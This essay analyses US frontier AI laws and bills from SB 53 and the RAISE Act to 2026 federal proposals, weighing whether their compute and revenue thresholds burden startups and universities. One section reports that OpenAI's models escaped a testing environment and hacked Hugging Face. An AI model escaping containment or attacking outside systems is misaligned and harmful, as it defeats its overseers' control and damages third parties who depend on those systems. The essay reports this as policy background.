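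The June text prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the worry about open weights raised by SB 1047 applied here too. But the AI Alliance overstated the liability. Harm by a third person counted only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the third person's act was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. It was unclear whether a court would expect a developer to have prevented the harm by keeping the weights private. As with SB 1047, small actors could lose access to future models but would keep the ones they were already using.

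Universities helped to fund the campaign against the bill even though it exempted their research. Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, reported that a group of technology companies and academic institutions spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on advertisements in about a month, which may have reached more than two million people. The exemption does not entirely rule out harm to universities, because it covers their own models and would not replace an open model that Meta decided to withhold. The universities were therefore defending their supply of other developers' models, since the bill placed no duties on them.

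Other opponents were less precise. amNY's *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law*, an opinion article about Governor Kathy Hochul's decision, opened with New York's "world-class universities" and thriving startups before calling the bill misguided. The bill exempted the universities' research, and very few startups could have met its spending test.

### What changed when Hochul signed

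Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite much of it. According to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the rewrite replaced the test based on $100 million of computing costs with a revenue threshold of $500 million and dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Dropping the ban removed most of the basis for the AI Alliance's argument about open weights.

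According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the amended RAISE Act has the same scope as SB 53, except that it keeps the university exemption and requires a link to New York. The separate clause on distilled models is therefore gone. The table below applies the three texts to hypothetical developers. The larger model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which cost about $278 million at 2025 prices.

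| Developer | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in June | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup that spends $6 million distilling a frontier model | No duties | No duties | No duties |
| Laboratory with no revenue that trains the larger model | Lighter duties | Full duties | Lighter duties |
| Company with $2 billion in revenue that trains the larger model | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |
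| Private university with $2 billion in revenue that trains the larger model for research | Full duties | No duties | No duties |
| Company with $2 billion in revenue whose largest model took 10^25 FLOP | No duties | No duties | No duties |

The revenue threshold helped the laboratory in the second row, which could spend more than $250 million on one model, but made no difference to the startup in the first row, which was already exempt.

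### Complaints that outlived the exemptions

On 14 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, White House AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". He said the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

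Some state AI laws do affect startups, especially laws that regulate uses such as hiring, and a small company selling in many states may have to follow several. But The Decoder linked the charge to Anthropic's support for SB 53, which was a bad example of harm to startups. Clark called the criticism "perplexing" and argued that simple national standards could protect smaller firms. When the dispute resumed in August 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company tried to support rules that slow frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Amodei has an obvious interest in saying so, but the thresholds in SB 53 support his claim.

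Andreessen Horowitz softened its position in one respect. Its podcast described SB 53's threshold as roughly the point at which most companies can cope with compliance, and Appenzeller said that at that size, the rules might still be "a speed bump" but would no longer kill a company. Perault said the May article was most often criticized for trying to exempt startups from bad policy instead of arguing for good policy, and he agreed. He wanted states to regulate harmful uses of AI and not its development, and said such rules would mostly need no exemption for small companies. His objection applies to frontier AI rules at any threshold, whether they cover Google or a company of seven people.

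## Laws in force, election money and federal bills, 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Opponents' predictions about small actors can now be checked against the companies the law has reached in its first eleven months. This comparison tests only the law's thresholds. SB 53 has no counterpart to SB 1047's liability for modified copies, so its record cannot show whether that liability would have driven developers to withhold their weights.

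### Who turned out to be covered

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that about five to eight companies fall under the law. The number is plausible, but Brookings is wrong that no current model passes the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which it places several orders of magnitude above today's training runs. If that were true, the law would cover nobody. Llama 3.1 405B was within a factor of three of the threshold in 2024. Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* charts estimates from Epoch AI, which tracks the computation behind AI models. Those estimates put xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 above the threshold in 2025.

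Developers mostly have to identify themselves as covered by the rules, since outsiders can only estimate how much computation a model took. Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" for SB 53 in December 2025, and OpenAI published a "Frontier Governance Framework" in May 2026, according to the website TensorFeed. Both companies also keep a voluntary safety policy that they can revise as they like.

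Anthropic describes SB 53 as formalising practices that "responsible labs already voluntarily follow". Anthropic supported the bill and has an interest in calling it easy to obey, but outside evidence supports the claim. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Most were very large companies such as Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon, but the twelve also included Cohere, a Canadian startup, and Magic, a small company that builds coding models.

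METR's list doesn't show which companies SB 53 covers, and a voluntary policy is cheaper than a binding one because nobody can fine a company for breaking it. Still, Magic's example suggests that a small, well-funded team can write a safety plan.

Universities remain far below the computation threshold in California's SB 53. One of the largest academic models is Apertus, which two Swiss public universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released in September 2025 with open weights and open training data. Its developers trained the 70-billion-parameter model on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 6% of the threshold. An academic group would need sixteen times as much computation, at a cost of about $205 million, before the law applied to its model.

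A startup could conceivably become subject to the heavier duties because of its investors. The $500 million revenue threshold includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates, and the law firm Steptoe, in *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, warns that these potentially include major investors. But the law defines an affiliate by control, which a venture fund with a 15% stake normally doesn't have. If a large company bought most of a laboratory's shares, its revenue would count. The startup must also have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, as The National Law Review notes.

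*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, treats "which companies should be subject to these policies" as one of the choices California is still making as it implements the law. The report's main concerns are that the state receive enough information about serious incidents and build up its capacity to check what companies report. Its advisers included Dean Ball, the early critic of SB 1047, who has since joined OpenAI.

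Some people who are usually wary of regulation also support this kind of law. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### New York and Illinois

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Dunne (2026), a commentary from George Washington University's centre for regulatory studies, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as apparently coordinated, with shared scope and definitions. A startup exempt in one of these states is therefore very likely exempt in the other two, which weakens the complaint that small firms must study a different frontier law in each state.

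Illinois added an annual audit by an independent third party. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but does not require audits or safety frameworks from large developers until a year later. Nobody can yet observe what the audits cost. The threshold is again 10^26 FLOP. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois’s New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) tells the firm's business clients that the act is not aimed at the tools most of them build or customise in-house.

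*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the technology industry fought the Illinois bill hard but that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join in. Those two companies are among the most certain to have to pay for the audits. The only rivals that would also have to pay are other companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which limits how far a wish to burden rivals could explain the two companies' position.

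### What compliance costs

Estimates of what AI rules cost small businesses usually concern laws other than those on frontier AI. Fortune's January article *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) says that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of an AI system and that California's privacy and cybersecurity requirements cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year. Its main example is a hiring tool that must satisfy separate rules in California, Colorado and New York City. A startup selling such a tool has a real grievance, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act did not cause it.

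The 17% matches a figure that researchers led by the Brussels think tank CEPS produced in 2021 for high-risk systems under the proposed EU AI Act. CEPS later explained that the figure applied only to a company that had not already taken any of the required measures, and not to AI spending in general.

To estimate roughly what the state frontier laws cost developers, suppose a large frontier developer employs ten extra people at $400,000 each to write its framework, assess risks and prepare reports, and pays $1 million for an outside audit. The total of $5 million would be 1% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.05% for one with $10 billion. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has to publish basic facts about each new model. If that takes one employee two weeks, it costs about $15,000, compared with around $205 million for the training run.

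These staffing numbers are assumptions, and a company that had never tested its models for dangerous abilities would have to spend more. Even five times the estimated cost would be far below the cost of the training run. A startup that trains no frontier model has no duties under these laws.

### An attack on an open-source host

The first serious incident after SB 53 took effect came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's own models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. Small developers depend on the company, which hosts many of the open models and datasets used by students and startups. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI then asked California to toughen the law, which it had once opposed.

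*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face and that Wiener called this a mistake. The attack was probably excluded because a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Arguments about small actors had nearly always concerned how regulation might harm them, but the attack showed that they can also be harmed when the rules for large developers are too weak.

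California's response could bring small developers under state rules for the first time. On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations for mandatory standards, independent testing and emergency shutdowns. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state should set "baseline standards that all AI companies must follow" and require independent verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. The recommendations listed in the announcement include no compute, cost or revenue threshold.

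Taken literally, "all AI companies" includes a three-person startup that fine-tunes an open model. Outside testing at every stage could cost such a firm more than its computing. The state may well intend a threshold, since the proposals build on SB 53 and mainly concern powerful models. But these are recommendations, and until a bill sets a threshold, a small developer who objects on its own behalf is reading the announcement correctly, whereas very few objections to SB 53 rested on a correct reading of that law.

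### Leading the Future

In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and a16z were among the backers of Leading the Future, a new network of super PACs with more than $100 million. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate advertising with them. Other backers included the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity. The group later said it had raised $125 million in 2025.

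Leading the Future says it supports candidates of either party who want one national policy on AI, and opposes those who would slow the technology down or leave companies with conflicting state laws. It ran advertisements for candidates such as Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas. In November 2025 it named its first target, Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. The group's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, argued that laws like his threatened American jobs and competitiveness.

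Startups and AI regulation played little part in the advertisements that voters saw. Think Big, an affiliate of the super PAC, attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies software to ICE, the federal immigration agency. Bores answered that he had left Palantir because of its work for ICE. Lonsdale, one of the super PAC's backers, co-founded Palantir.

Leading the Future's choice of message suggests that its strategists did not expect Manhattan Democrats to be moved by the burdens on frontier AI developers, large or small. The argument that the rules would hurt startups appeared mainly in letters, memos and podcasts aimed at legislators and people in the industry. Because the advertisements left that argument out, the group is also a poor example of a campaign that used small firms as cover. It said openly that it wanted national rules and fewer state ones, and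 its best-known donors were an investment firm and an executive of a company that the RAISE Act would regulate.

By the end of 2025, Governor Hochul and the legislators had agreed to give the RAISE Act the kind of revenue threshold that a16z wanted, which left little to fight about if the aim was to protect startups. The campaign against Bores continued in 2026, which is further evidence that it had another purpose.

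A large company also funded the other side. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and was founded by two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson. TechCrunch reported that month that an affiliated super PAC was spending $450,000 to support Bores, while Leading the Future had spent about $1.1 million against him. Anthropic favoured transparency rules that it already followed, so its donation served its own interests as well as its stated principles.

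### Three federal bills and a leaked draft

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. Transformer described all three that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the oldest of the three bills, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Under the bill, licensed outside evaluators would assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. Trahan's November revision treats federal rules as a minimum and adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that build their own successors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR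 Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of what their models do.

A bill's definition of a covered developer matters more when its duties are heavier. A small firm that unexpectedly crossed the compute threshold would have to publish a page of facts under a disclosure law like SB 53, but under an approval rule it would have to wait for permission to release its model. A startup that spends $500,000 a month and waits three months to release its only product loses $1.5 million before earning anything, while a company the size of Google could release something else in the meantime. Startups that build on other companies' models could also get new models later under an approval rule, though that delay is a much smaller loss than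 the closure of open weights that critics of SB 1047 had feared.

On 16 October Politico published a fourth text, a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. The draft drew criticism from two sides, including safety advocates who thought it too weak. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

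David Sacks, who a year earlier had accused Anthropic of damaging startups, asked on X on 17 October whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the draft bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St. reproduced the post in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) and interpreted it as a warning for startups far below the frontier.

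### Would 10^25 FLOP sweep in most of Silicon Valley?

Sacks was right that 10^25 FLOP no longer marks the frontier. GPT-4 passed that threshold in early 2023, and Epoch estimates that Grok 4's training compute was about fifty times the threshold. Reaching it now costs $20 million, which many venture-backed companies could raise.

But the framework Anthropic proposed in June combines a computation threshold with a financial one (Anthropic, 2026). It would cover only developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and who also either earn more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports the same conditions and adds that fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue.

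Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the leaked draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" in a statement reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Sacks's prediction is therefore wrong about startups if the draft keeps the second condition, but part of his warning is sound if the drafters left it out or weakened it.

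The table shows how much the second condition matters, using hypothetical developers.

| Developer | 10^25 FLOP alone | Anthropic's June framework | SB 53's heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Startup with $20 million in revenue and a model of the same size | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Software company with $800 million in AI revenue and a model of the same size | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
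| Laboratory with no revenue that spends $1.2 billion a year on research and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Company with $2 billion in AI revenue and a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The university in the first row is close to a real case. Training Apertus took 63% of 10^25 FLOP, so a successor trained with 1.6 times as much computation would cross a 10^25 threshold that had no second condition. Under such a threshold, Li's forecast that the rules would eventually cover universities, which was remote under SB 1047, would come true within a model generation or two.

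As the laboratory in the fourth row shows, the framework narrows SB 53's gap for companies that have billions from investors but nothing to sell. Its alternative test, based on research spending, would catch the biggest spenders among them. Those companies have reason to dislike the framework, but they are hardly typical startups. Anthropic's 2025 proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, had already mentioned $1 billion in research or capital spending as a possible threshold, alongside $100 million in revenue. The 2026 framework raised the revenue threshold fivefold, which favours smaller companies.

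### How many developers are above each line

Epoch had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, from perhaps a dozen developers, several of them Chinese. The chart that Shen and Lim reproduce shows three models from two developers above 10^26 FLOP. The number has since grown. Anthropic, for instance, has a compliance framework for SB 53, which it would need only if it had trained or started training a model above that threshold.

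In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning projected these counts to the end of 2028. They extrapolated the total computation used for training and divided it among models in line with past patterns. Their 90% confidence intervals were 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

A count of models overstates the number of regulated companies, because most developers at this scale train several. If each trains two and a half, roughly the ratio in 2025, the forecast for the lower threshold implies about 40 to 120 developers worldwide. Y Combinator alone funds several hundred startups a year. Even with no second condition, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would not cover most of Silicon Valley in 2028, though it would cover many more companies than the five to eight Brookings estimated for SB 53.

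Sacks said "eventually," so his claim could still come true, and falling computing prices would make that more likely. If prices follow their long-run trend, the cost of crossing each threshold would change as follows.

| Year | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $20 million | $205 million |
| 2028 | $11 million | $106 million |
| 2031 | $4 million | $39 million |
| 2036 | $0.8 million | $8 million |

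By 2031 an ordinary startup could afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, and by 2036 so could a well-funded academic department. Most would still have no reason to, since they could rent or download a better one. Companies that sell legal or medical scheduling software seldom train a large model from scratch now, although many could afford to train a small one. A threshold based on computation alone would therefore eventually cover some thousands of capable small teams, but probably not most Silicon Valley companies.

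Fine-tuning could bring far more developers under the rules. The June framework refers to models "requiring more than" 10^25 FLOP of training but does not specify whose computation counts. If the original training counts, a student who fine-tunes a copy of Llama 3.1 405B for a few hundred dollars has developed a model above the threshold. Without the second condition, that reading would immediately cover a large share of Silicon Valley. A federal bill could prevent this by using SB 53's definition, which counts only a developer's own computation.

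With the second condition, the student is exempt however the computation is counted. Sacks would then be right only about successful software companies. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor and trains some of its own models, said in November 2025 that it had passed $1 billion in annualised revenue, a few years after its founding. As training gets cheaper, nearly every software company with $500 million in AI revenue will be able to cross the compute threshold, so the revenue test will decide almost every case. Such companies may reasonably ask why a modest in-house model should put them under the same rules as OpenAI, but they can afford lawyers, and few people would call them startups by then.

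Mistral would be the hardest case. Training Mistral Large 4 probably took 2–3 × 10^25 FLOP, so whether the framework covered the company would depend on when its AI revenue passed $500 million or its research spending reached $1 billion.

An outdated fixed threshold is a problem for everyone, not only for startups. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, warns in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that an overly broad definition would impose needless regulation on relatively benign models. Kumar and Manning examined one alternative, a threshold at a tenth of the largest training run to date. In their median forecast, it would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That would protect small developers well, but as the largest runs grew, the law would stop covering new models as capable as those that had worried legislators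 a few years earlier. Anthropic suggests adding a capability-based threshold over time, which would address that danger but could bring back the uncertainty of SB 1047's performance clause.

### Whom the SAFE AI Act's liability clause would reach

The SAFE AI Act's liability clause deserves more attention from small developers than the dispute over 10^25 FLOP. According to Transformer, the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, such a clause could give Hugging Face a claim against OpenAI without a long argument about whether OpenAI had been careless.

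Startups that build on another company's model would probably gain from developer liability. If a travel agency's booking agent, running on a large developer's model, breaks into an airline's system, the airline can easily sue the agency today. Developer liability would shift some of that risk to the company that trained the model and can afford insurance. The developer might offset some of the benefit to startups by raising prices to recover the cost or by forbidding riskier uses.

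A startup that fine-tunes an open-weight model and sells the result as an agent would be responsible for the agent's actions if fine-tuning is enough to make it the developer. A hobbyist who publishes a modified copy might be responsible too. An agent that wrongly deletes a stranger's database might cause $200,000 of damage, which is far below the catastrophic scale of SB 1047 but enough to close a firm of three people. Existing law requires the victim to prove negligence, and a clause removing that requirement would add a real burden for developers.

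If the original developer remains liable instead, the argument about open weights is stronger than it was in 2024. A company that publishes weights cannot supervise the agents that strangers build from them, and unintended actions by agents are far more common than chemical attacks. A developer might then expect lawsuits as a routine result of releasing weights, whereas under SB 1047 they would have been a remote possibility.

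Two provisions in the final text of SB 1047 offer a partial solution. One set thresholds for fine-tuning, and the other excluded harms that the original model had not materially enabled. The same provisions in the SAFE AI Act would protect hobbyists and most startups but leave OpenAI fully liable for an attack like the one on Hugging Face.
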